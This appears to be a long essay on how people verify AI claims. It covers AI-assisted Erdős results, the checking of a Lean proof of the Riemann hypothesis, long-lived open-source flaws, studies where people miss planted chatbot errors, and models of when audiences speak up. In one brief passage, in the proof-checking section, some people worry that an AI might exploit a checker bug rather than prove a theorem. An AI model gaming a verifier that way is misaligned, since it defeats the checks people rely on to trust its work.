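In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems. "Open" meant only that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, knew of no solution. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Weil deleted the post.

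The evidence against Weil was public because the solutions were already in print, but a reader had to know what "open" meant on that website. Bloom knew because he had written the site. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, accused the model of having "regurgitated" other people's answers as its own. That seems unfair, because GPT-5 had found papers that Bloom had missed, and it was Weil who claimed the solutions were new.

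Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, repeated the mistake on Christmas morning. He posted an AI proof of Problem 333 as the first of its kind, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026, Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. AI was therefore solving open Erdős problems less than three months after Weil's false claim in October.

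In May a Google DeepMind team announced that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. The same month, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI released the result with a paper in which nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof, so readers did not have to rely on the company's claim alone. In August OpenAI announced ten more advances, three of them on Erdős problems.

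Few results get nine expert readers. Bloom told Quanta Magazine about AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages whose authors cannot check them: "no human has read it, and no human is going to read it." Such a proof is open to inspection but unchecked, as Cursor's code was before anybody tried to compile it.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof has 17 million lines and would take 197 days to read at one line per second without stopping. Mathematicians nevertheless knew by the next day that it was correct.

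They could know this because the proof is in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. An ordinary paper leaves out steps that an expert can fill in, and referees decide whether to believe them. A formal proof includes every step, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes it as a proof checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean's kernel, a small program at its centre, checks whether each step follows by a permitted rule and rejects the proof if any step does not.

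Formal proofs used to take too much work for everyday use. Hales puts the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, at about 20 years of human work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The kernel doesn't remove every need for trust. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) sets out four questions to ask about an AI-written proof. The people who maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, answered all four for Alpöge's proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

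**Does the formal statement say what it should?** A computer can't settle this, because it has no access to what mathematicians mean by "the Riemann hypothesis". Somebody has to read the statement. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces it, and in ordinary notation it reads:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2.

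Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function. Its zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are well understood, so the second condition excludes them. The third excludes 1, where ζ is undefined, because Lean gives every function a value everywhere. The statement also depends on Lean's convention that natural numbers start at 0, which makes −2(n + 1) begin at −2. If they started at 1, the list would begin at −4, and the known zero at −2 would make the statement false.

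Xena shows the same trap with Fermat's Last Theorem. A short Lean version states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. It looks right and compiles, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error is fairly harmless, since any attempt to prove the statement would fail. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If somebody restricted the Riemann statement to values of s with real part greater than 1, it would become an easy theorem, because ζ has no zeros there. Lean would accept the proof, which could still be labelled a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

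The risk varies considerably between theorems. The Riemann statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it before Alpöge's release. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that the release's further statements, about related functions called Dirichlet L-functions, were its own and so had not had that scrutiny. Even so, people had to read only twenty-odd of the 17 million lines. According to Xena, an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups would have about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and there is no known claim that anyone has checked them all carefully.

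Sometimes the formal statement is openly different from the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code in these cases proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

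**Does the code compile?** Dozens of people reported that Alpöge's did. This was the question that Cursor's browser failed.

A familiar symbol could in principle be given a new meaning somewhere in the 17 million lines, so Alpöge's theorem might not have been the Riemann statement it appeared to be. Volunteers therefore wrote the Riemann statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly that statement.

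**Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel, like other software, has bugs. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that people found very few serious ones over many years, until powerful AI models produced a short spike of discoveries in 2026, both in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI try this unless somebody asked it to.

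One safeguard is to run several checkers written by different programmers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Breitner added another safeguard with con-leche, a checker with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, given the usual axioms of set theory. It checked Alpöge's whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on Andrew Sutherland's machine at MIT. Sutherland put the files online with instructions, so anyone whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check.

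Older versions of con-leche and a related program declined the proof because they could not handle one construction in it. Sutherland labels this "not a rejection", but a hasty reader of the logs might have wrongly reported it as one.

Confidence in Alpöge's proof therefore rests on tests that would have failed visibly if a step had been wrong, not on the absence of complaints. People ran these tests and published the results. The tests don't explain why the hypothesis is true, and the Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to mathematicians working out the new ideas. But viewers who only want to know whether the claim is correct can rely on the tests without understanding the proof.

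### Are enough eyeballs enough?

Programmers have a saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Eric Raymond coined it in his 1990s essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, about why open-source software, whose code anyone may read, works so well. It means that a problem too hard for one programmer will be obvious to somebody in a large enough group.

Heartbleed is the standard example of a serious error that survived in code anyone could inspect. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source program that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic, and it could expose passwords and secret keys. A second developer reviewed the faulty code and missed the flaw, which was released in March 2012 and remained until April 2014. Huge companies depended on OpenSSL, but it had only one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Each company could free ride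 by leaving the others to read the code.

OpenSSL had many users but few readers, so a defender of the saying can rightly answer that it never had enough eyeballs. But if every surviving flaw is taken as proof that too few people looked, the saying is hard to refute. It is useful only if public code does attract enough readers.

The average life of a flaw gives some idea. Alexopoulos and colleagues, in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), estimated that security flaws in large open-source projects last about four years before somebody fixes them. The average was about two years in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, and seven in OpenSSL. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which the share of flaws still there after t years is

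S(t) = e^(−t/4)

for an average of four years. By this formula 78% of flaws survive their first year and 14% survive eight. If most bugs were shallow, a large share should disappear soon after release. The curve instead implies a constant rate of discovery, so a flaw that has lasted five years is no more likely to come to light in the sixth than it was in the first. These figures also leave out every flaw that nobody has found yet.

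More people working on the same code may even hurt. In a 2009 study of the Linux kernel, Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a security flaw as files with fewer contributors. But they counted people who edited the code, and developers presumably edit complicated files more often, so the study is weak evidence about the value of readers.

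A newer example came in October 2026, when the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind roughly seven in ten websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* reports that the flaws were in every version since 2012, and the code was public that whole time.

Lack of attention explains only part of the delay. In 2024 five specialists spent 57 days on the first outside audit of PHP's core in years. One of them, Mihail Kirov, recalls in Tolmo's account that they reported two problems in the same part of the code that later caused the emergency. They could make PHP crash there and suspected something more serious, but they were short of time, and their test setup happened to hide the worst effects. They classified what they had found as a way to knock a website offline, when it could let an attacker take over the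 server.

While fixing one of the reported problems, a PHP developer then saw the first signs of the deeper flaw. In *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the PHP Foundation admits that the work stalled for months because every possible fix had drawbacks and the small security team decided by consensus. It calls the delay "a structural failure". Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that a small group of maintainers had known of the flaw. Outsiders could not have learned of it from the published audit, because the pages on both findings were blank until a fix was ready. There was a good reason to withhold them, but it meant that outsiders could infer nothing about this code from the public silence.

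AI-assisted audits brought new reports of the flaw in August 2026. On 11 August, a researcher at the security firm Calif showed how serious it was, and OpenAI reported the same root cause. The security company Wiz sent in a further report on 24 August. A Google researcher and a Finnish company likewise discovered Heartbleed independently, after it had gone unreported for two years. Such coincidences would be rare if flaws came to light through a slow accumulation of readers. They suggest that discovery depends more on when capable people start searching and what tools they use. However, Calif was working within an OpenAI programme, so shared methods may partly explain the two reports on 11 August.

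Making it easy to search for flaws also creates work for the people who maintain the code. Between the start of July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A person still makes every decision and works on every fix. Fixes continued after the October release. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported seven more critical fixes on 19 November, including one for an incomplete earlier repair.

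### What openness adds

Published code let strangers show that Cursor's browser did not compile and correct the critics who called it a mere copy of Servo. Code can also be checked again years later. Auditors in 2026 could examine PHP code from 2012 with tools that didn't exist when it was new, but a viewer with better tools can learn little more from the Gemini video.

But being able to inspect the code or the proof helps little until somebody does it. In the first hour after Truell's post, the code was open but, as far as anyone knows, no outsider had yet managed to run it. A viewer reassured by the link to the code was relying on a check that had not happened. It is safer to ask who has run the code or checked the proof, and what result they got. Sutherland's page gave this information for the Riemann hypothesis on the day of the release, including the minute each check finished.

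## How often do people miss AI errors that researchers planted?

Anyone could test Cursor's browser by compiling it, and Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis by running a proof checker. Most AI answers can't be tested this way, so a reader has to notice that something is wrong. Researchers can plant errors to measure how often readers notice them. In the experiments below, people missed about half to most of the errors, often when they could have checked on the same screen.

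### A statistics tutor with planted mistakes

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics on an online course site similar to Coursera. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic a learner was studying. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot as much as they liked, along with an online textbook and search engines. Every answer from the chatbot had a button below it for reporting a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for using it.

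Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a Stevens News release from Li's university. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for a group whose chatbot made no errors.

The 15% may understate how many learners noticed an error, since some may not have bothered to press the button. But learners who noticed an error and worked around it should have scored about as well as the group without errors. Even if everyone else got every problem wrong, the most favourable ends of the two score ranges imply that no more than half of the learners (30 divided by 60) worked around the errors. The real share was presumably much lower, since people who believe a wrong explanation still get some problems right. Most of the learners who didn't report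 an error therefore probably hadn't noticed one.

The comparison was quasi-experimental, which usually means that researchers did not assign people to groups entirely at random. Part of the gap in scores may therefore come from differences that already existed between the groups.

People with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. The errors lowered scores most among women and people who knew little statistics beforehand. Learners who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

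Li and colleagues also looked at how the learners decided what to check. Some compared an answer with what they already knew and stopped there if the two agreed. This works for a statistician, but a beginner knows too little to catch many errors this way. Others assumed that the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were, especially when the topic was new to them.

In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried two changes to the chatbot. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved a logical fallacy, but did not make them consult other resources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty led learners to adopt fewer of its wrong answers, but had mixed effects on how much they learned. The mixed result is not surprising, because a warning on every answer doesn't help learners decide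 which answers to doubt.

### Following wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) instead measured whether people give a wrong answer after an AI has suggested it. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

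Each participant had seven puzzles, and those with access to ChatGPT could consult it on each one. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short justification. In the first experiment, 238 people had access to ChatGPT and 121 did not.

| Condition in the first experiment | Puzzles solved |
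|---|---|
| No ChatGPT | 45.8% |
| ChatGPT available and correct | 71.0% |
| ChatGPT available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted ChatGPT on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time. People with access to ChatGPT were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without access), although about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

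The 79.8% fairly measures how often people failed to reject an error, but it exaggerates the harm because many of them would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. Wrong advice lowered the share of puzzles solved by 14.3 percentage points, averaged over all puzzles, including those for which people never opened ChatGPT. If having ChatGPT available made no difference unless people opened it, the loss on puzzles where they did consult it was about 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528). Wrong advice therefore replaced a right answer in roughly a quarter of those consultations, and in about half it agreed with a mistake the person would have made alone.

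Shaw and Nave call the pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The term may be too strong, because someone who thought about the bat-and-ball problem, arrived at 10 cents and then saw ChatGPT agree would look the same in the data as someone who had not thought at all.

People followed wrong advice less often when they received both money and feedback. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still followed more than half of it. Because they received both money and feedback, the experiment doesn't show how much each one helped. In the second experiment, Shaw and Nave set a 30-second limit, which made people solve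 fewer puzzles but barely changed how often they followed wrong advice.

Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to do so.

### Most people say that they check

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least sometimes. At first, this seems hard to reconcile with a 15% chance of reporting an error.

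The three quarters are 669 of 890 valid answers, or 45% of the whole sample, and more than a third of that sample did not use generative AI at all. This explains only a small part of the gap, because the learners in the statistics experiment were using AI too.

It matters more that Kelley and colleagues counted people who ever check, while Li and colleagues measured the chance of catching a particular error. Only 13% of the answers said "always". Some invented numbers show how far apart the two measures can be. If 75% of people check sometimes, those people check a third of the answers they get, and a check exposes an error 60% of the time, the chance of catching a given error is

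0.75 × 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.15

Everyone in this example has answered the survey truthfully, and 85% of errors still get through.

People also choose which AI answers to check. In the survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, seems absurd or contradicts what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that these users may skip the check when errors are hard to spot. People also meant different things by checking. A quarter of the survey responses described comparing the output with other sources, while some described reading it over for grammar or tone.

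*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on AI falsehoods and proposes measuring separately whether people doubt an answer, try to check it, succeed in checking it and then rely on it. Most of the studies it reviews measured only reliance. Doubt alone seems to achieve little. The review cites a trial in which the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes made no difference to how medical students took its diagnostic advice.

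People who try to check an AI's answers can still miss errors. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer, and half of the answers were wrong. All the participants had degrees, but none had a medical job. The screen also included links and a Google search panel. The group with the plainest version of the screen clicked links on 56% of the questions and searched on 34%, but still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

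Participants accepted about four fifths of the correct answers and about half of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. But each question had only two possible replies, so guessing at random would also have led them to accept half of the wrong answers. One participant reported checking carefully by web search and being very confident, but got 50% of the questions right.

The same experiment weakly suggests that people overstate how much they check. Participants in the plain group said they had searched the internet for roughly half of the questions, but the software recorded searches for about a third. Some may have searched in another window, where the software could not detect it.

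### Why one person misses an error

People notice errors more easily when something looks wrong with the text, and fluent writing removes that clue. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 68% of the users it studied said they had come across AI falsehoods. More than half of those users named poor quality as the main sign. One participant who had never noticed any falsehoods said, "I can't rule out being affected".

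*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which longer AI explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Explanations that included "I am not sure" made people less confident. Length isn't the same as fluency, and the answers came from models that are now old. Still, the follow-up by Li and colleagues also suggests that length matters, since shorter answers helped learners find some of the errors.

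A small brain-recording experiment suggests that people who miss a fluent error may not register it even faintly. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) reports that the brain responses of 27 participants to false and true words differed only when they recognised the false words as false. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a weak response to the missed errors.

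People can also fail to check an AI's answer because it agrees with what they already believe, as some of the statistics learners did. *What's the Difference?* (2026) reports the closest experiment, in which people diagnosed themselves with a medical condition and then received an AI's recommendation. When the AI disagreed, they changed their diagnosis in 148 of 324 trials. Those who kept their diagnosis became slightly less confident, but they lost less confidence than people gained when the AI agreed.

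That experiment measured confidence and changes of mind, not whether people looked anything up. It is a reasonable guess that people who have just become surer of something won't look it up. A viewer of the GPT-5 launch livestream who had learned the equal-transit explanation of flight at school would have heard GPT-5 confirm it, and would have had no reason to look up how wings work.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports five studies of people who did tasks with an AI's help. People relied less on wrong advice when an explanation made the mistake more obvious, and when a correct answer earned them more money. The paper suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. One respondent to Kelley and colleagues described the same trade-off: "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

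Some unchecked errors look less like carelessness when people have little at stake. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9% of people said that a high-stakes subject prompts them to double-check an AI's answer. Hardly anyone watching Microsoft's Bing demonstration had anything at stake in Gap's operating margin, so few had a reason to check it.

An interface can also discourage checking by seeming to have done it already. Villavicencio and colleagues showed one group the AI's reasoning as a diagram, with an uncertainty score for each step. That group clicked links on 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the plain group, and was no more accurate. Showing an AI's reasoning on screen during a demonstration might affect viewers similarly, though this experiment didn't test demonstrations.

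### From users to viewers

In most of these experiments, people used a tool alone and had to produce answers. Viewers of a demonstration only watch, and the company has chosen every question. A suspicious viewer can't ask the AI a follow-up question, and no one pays viewers for finding errors or tells them afterwards which answers were wrong.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, come closest to passive viewing. They asked people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose details that their AI almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the last of five experiments, the AI's answer appeared on the screen unprompted, and 1% of responses were "I don't know", compared with 35% when there was no AI. When people gained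 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, the figures were 7% and 39%.

An AI's answer can evidently influence people who didn't ask for it. In an earlier experiment in the series, participants chose whether to see the advice, and the results were similar. Without money at stake, access to the AI raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. But even the participants who hadn't asked for advice had to answer a question, whereas a viewer can watch an AI plan a holiday without forming any opinion about whether the plan is right.

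Other differences make the audience more likely to catch an error. Li and colleagues recruited learners, and Villavicencio and colleagues excluded people with medical jobs, while the audience for Google's Bard animation included astronomers who had worked on pictures of exoplanets. Viewers can also pause and replay a recording, and some are journalists or competitors hoping to find a mistake. The 15% chance of reporting an error therefore probably overestimates a typical viewer's chance and greatly underestimates that of the viewer best placed to catch the error. It also leaves out any effect of other people's presence, because each learner worked with the chatbot alone.

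The AI models in these experiments were mostly weaker than the ones companies show today. This difference matters less because the researchers controlled which answers were wrong and measured how people responded. But if newer models make fewer absurd-looking errors, people who check only when something looks suspicious will check even less often.

### Estimating the errors that two checkers missed

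Outside researchers cannot plant errors in a company's launch video, but they can have two people check it separately and compare their lists to estimate how many errors both missed.

Suppose one checker, Ana, finds 12 errors, and another, Ben, finds 10. Six errors are on both lists. Ben has found 6 of Ana's 12, which suggests that Ben finds about half of the errors there are. If Ben's 10 errors are half of the total, the total is 20. In general, if the checkers find a and b errors and share m of them, the estimate is

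N = (a × b) / m = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together, Ana and Ben have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so about 4 remain unseen. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many reappear in the next. Ana's list can replace planted errors because comparing Ben's findings with it shows how much he misses.

The estimate assumes that the checkers are independent, meaning that Ben is as likely to find an error that Ana missed as one that she found. This assumption is usually false, even if the two have never met, because some errors are easier to find than others.

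Imagine a demonstration with 30 errors. Ten are easy, and each checker has an 80% chance of finding any one of them. The other 20 are hard, and the chance is 10%. On average, each checker finds 8 easy errors and 2 hard ones, which makes 10. They share 6.4 easy errors (10 × 0.8 × 0.8) and 0.2 hard ones (20 × 0.1 × 0.1). The estimate is

(10 × 10) / 6.6 ≈ 15

The true number is twice that. The checkers have found about 13 different errors and would conclude that only 2 were left, when in fact there are about 17. The hard errors are correlated misses, which both checkers overlook for the same reason. More generally, if p and q are the two checkers' chances of finding an average error, and c is the covariance, which measures how far their successes go together, the estimate comes out near

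N × pq / (pq + c)

The estimate is too low when c is positive, as it is here, and too high when c is negative. Fluent wording and shared beliefs would both lower the estimate, because they make many people miss the same errors. The estimate might be too high if Ana mainly checked the charts and Ben mainly checked the text, so that their lists hardly overlapped.

False alarms also distort the estimate, so someone has to verify both lists first. If Ben's list includes several false alarms that Ana's does not, b grows while m stays the same, and the estimate rises.

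When the counts are small, a slight change in overlap can shift the estimate a lot, even if the checkers are independent. If Ana and Ben had shared 5 errors instead of 6, the estimate would be 24 errors, including 7 that neither saw. If they had shared 8, it would be 15, including 1 that neither saw.

The Bing demonstration had two known checkers, Dmitri Brereton and the researcher who accused Brereton of plagiarism. If they worked separately, as Brereton maintained, comparing their lists could give a rough minimum for the number of errors in the demonstration. But the overlap would not help estimate how many errors both had missed if one had copied from the other.

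## Why does a larger audience not guarantee that someone speaks up?

An audience can find nearly every error even if each of its members misses most of them. In the experiment with the faulty statistics tutor, a learner had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Suppose that every viewer of a demonstration has the same chance, p, of finding an error, and that one viewer's success or failure is independent of everyone else's. One viewer misses the error with probability 1 − p, and all n viewers miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

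P(found) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each viewer independently has a 15% chance of catching an error (p = 0.15), the chance that at least one catches it is 80% with ten viewers and 99% with thirty. If launch audiences worked this way, thirty viewers would be enough to check a demonstration, and an audience of thousands would miss almost nothing.

Microsoft's Bing demonstration had far more than thirty viewers, yet for six days nobody publicly challenged its wrong figures for Gap. The arithmetic is right, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The formula also gives only the chance that someone finds an error, and someone who finds one may still keep quiet.

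### Most viewers are not checking

Unlike the learners, people who watch a launch video have no problems to solve, so their p may be close to zero. In an invented example, one viewer in 1,000 cares about a particular figure, one in 100 of those opens the source document, and one in ten of those compares the right two numbers, which makes p one in a million.

When p is this small, the formula is very nearly

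P(found) ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

where np is the average number of viewers who find the error. A million viewers with a one-in-a-million chance each will produce one finder on average, but "on average" includes the times when there are two or three and the times when there are none. The chance of at least one is only 63%. Reaching 95% takes three million viewers, and an audience of 100,000 would find the error less than 10% of the time.

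Using the same p for everyone, though, underestimates an audience's chance of finding an error, because viewers differ. If nine of ten viewers each have about a 5.6% chance of noticing the error and the tenth is an expert who never misses, the average is still 15%. But the group finds the error every time, compared with 80% of the time if every viewer has a 15% chance. This is roughly what happened when Google's Bard made a mistake about exoplanets that reached astronomers who already knew the answer.

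Chance alone could explain the six-day wait for an objection to Bing's figures. Suppose people find the error at random times, one every three days on average. The chance that nobody has found it after six days is then e^(−6/3), or about 14%. If one person finds it every six days on average, the chance is 37%. At least two people seem to have found errors in the Bing demonstration within about a week, so rates of roughly this size are plausible.

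### Errors that everyone misses together

Differences between errors have the opposite effect to differences between viewers. Suppose that 30% of errors rest on a false belief that the whole audience shares, so that nobody can recognise them. The chance of finding an error picked at random is then

P(found) = 0.7 × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

where p now refers only to the other 70% of errors. However large n becomes, the result stays below 70%. For a fair comparison with the first formula, the average viewer should still find 15% of all errors, which requires a p of about 21% for the errors that people can find.

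| Viewers | Every error has a 15% chance | 30% of errors have no chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 10 | 80% | 64% |
| 30 | 99% | 70% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 70% |

A single viewer does equally well in both cases, so researchers can't use only the average from people tested one at a time, such as the 15% for the statistics tutor, to tell how much a crowd would add. They would also need to know whether different people missed the same errors.

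An audience of millions probably rarely shares a belief without exception. GPT-5's explanation of flight repeated something many people learn at school, but programmers objected to it the same day. If one viewer in 10,000 knows better, an audience of a million includes about 100 people who do. Shared beliefs are more dangerous in a small audience with similar training, such as a room of technology reporters.

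Adding viewers is more likely to stop raising the chance that someone speaks up when those viewers lack evidence of the error. People could not have learned from Google's Gemini video that staff had typed the prompts, no matter how often they replayed it.

Viewers may also share a reason for not checking, even when checking takes one click. Bodishtianu, Gaozhao and Zhang (2025), in *The motivation and consequence of fact-checking behavior*, asked 662 Americans to judge whether 18 news items were true. Some participants could press a button to see the correct verdict for up to nine items. They judged 72% of the items correctly, compared with 54% for participants without the button. Those with the button used it on about 40% of the items, or seven of their nine chances. They were less likely to press it for stories they had already heard of or thought were easy to judge.

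A bonus of 20 cents for each correct judgement didn't make people check more, and neither did a bonus of a dollar in a follow-up experiment. Bodishtianu and colleagues conclude that the main constraint is limited attention, because people don't look for information when they feel they already have enough. The bonus result isn't decisive, since participants who were already using seven of nine checks had little room to use more. In an earlier experiment by Shaw and Nave, people resisted wrong advice from ChatGPT more often when they got both money and immediate feedback. The bonus result suggests that the feedback may have mattered more than the money.

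In another follow-up, Bodishtianu and colleagues made people more familiar with the news beforehand, and they were 15% less likely to check it. Somebody who has seen the same viral demonstration four times in a day may likewise find its claims familiar. Repeat viewing could therefore make an audience look larger while making each viewer less inclined to check. The experiment used news stories, and nobody seems to have tested this with product launches.

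Many people also stay silent because checking a claim takes effort. On X, users write and rate corrections to posts through Community Notes, and a note becomes public only if enough raters who usually disagree find it helpful. In *The Laziness of the Crowd*, Wack, Warren and Alam (2026) collected about 2,250 vaccine-related posts from 18 months of Community Notes data and asked 382 people how hard the claims would be to check. Notes on claims that seemed harder to check were less likely to become public.

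Wack and colleagues attribute this to raters avoiding the mental effort. Harder claims might also attract worse notes or be closer to the truth, so the researchers used an AI fact-checking process to help rule out such explanations. The difficulty scores came from survey participants, and the raters may find different claims difficult. If Wack and colleagues are right, a volunteer crowd does worst on claims that are plausible and tedious to verify, as Bing's figures for Gap were.

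### Leaving it to somebody else

Psychologists use the term "bystander effect" for each person's tendency to help less often when more people are present. The standard example is the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, which almost 40 neighbours supposedly watched without calling the police. That story went uncorrected for decades until researchers found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses.

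Even where the effect is real, a crowd can be large enough to make up for each person being less willing to act. In 1985, the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game, the volunteer's dilemma, in which larger numbers don't make up for this. Each of n people can perform a task at a personal cost c. If at least one of them does, everybody gains a benefit b, which is larger than c. They all decide at the same time, without consulting one another. For a demonstration, the task might be posting a correction, c the trouble of writing it, and b what each viewer gains from having it.

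A person alone would act, because b − c is better than nothing. In a group, each person would prefer somebody else to do it. Suppose that everyone acts with the same probability v and that nobody could do better by behaving differently. Acting and waiting must then pay equally well, since otherwise everyone would choose whichever paid more. Acting pays b − c for certain. Waiting pays b if at least one of the other n − 1 people acts, so

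b − c = b × (1 − (1 − v)^(n−1))

which simplifies to

(1 − v)^(n−1) = c/b

The left side is the chance that all the others do nothing. It has to equal c/b in a group of any size, because a person who thought the others less reliable than that would act, and a person who thought them more reliable would wait. The chance that all n people do nothing follows by raising both sides to the power n/(n − 1):

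P(nobody acts) = (1 − v)^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the results are:

| People | Chance that each acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 19.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00016% | 1.6 | 20.0% |

Adding people to an audience doesn't add volunteers, because everyone else becomes less likely to speak up by just enough to offset the newcomers. In an audience of a million, nobody speaks up one time in five, even though any one of them would certainly have done so alone. Most of this increase in failure occurs by the time the audience reaches ten people, and growing from a hundred to a million barely changes the failure rate.

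Once the group is large, the effort of speaking up matters much more than the number of people. If posting a correction took effort worth only a hundredth of the benefit, the chance of silence in a large crowd would be 1%. Weesie and Franzen analysed a version of the model in which the volunteers split the effort equally. This makes people more willing to act, but in the model each person still becomes less willing as the group grows, and larger groups still do worse.

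### Where the model fits badly

Experiments support the model's prediction about individuals better than its prediction about groups. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) had people play the game in groups of various sizes. People volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but the share of groups with no volunteer did not rise with group size, contrary to the model's prediction.

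Both findings make sense if willingness to volunteer falls more slowly with group size than the model predicts. In a group of 100 with c/b = 0.2, the model predicts that each person volunteers only 1.6% of the time. If each person volunteered 5% of the time, the chance that nobody volunteered would be 0.95^100, or 0.6%.

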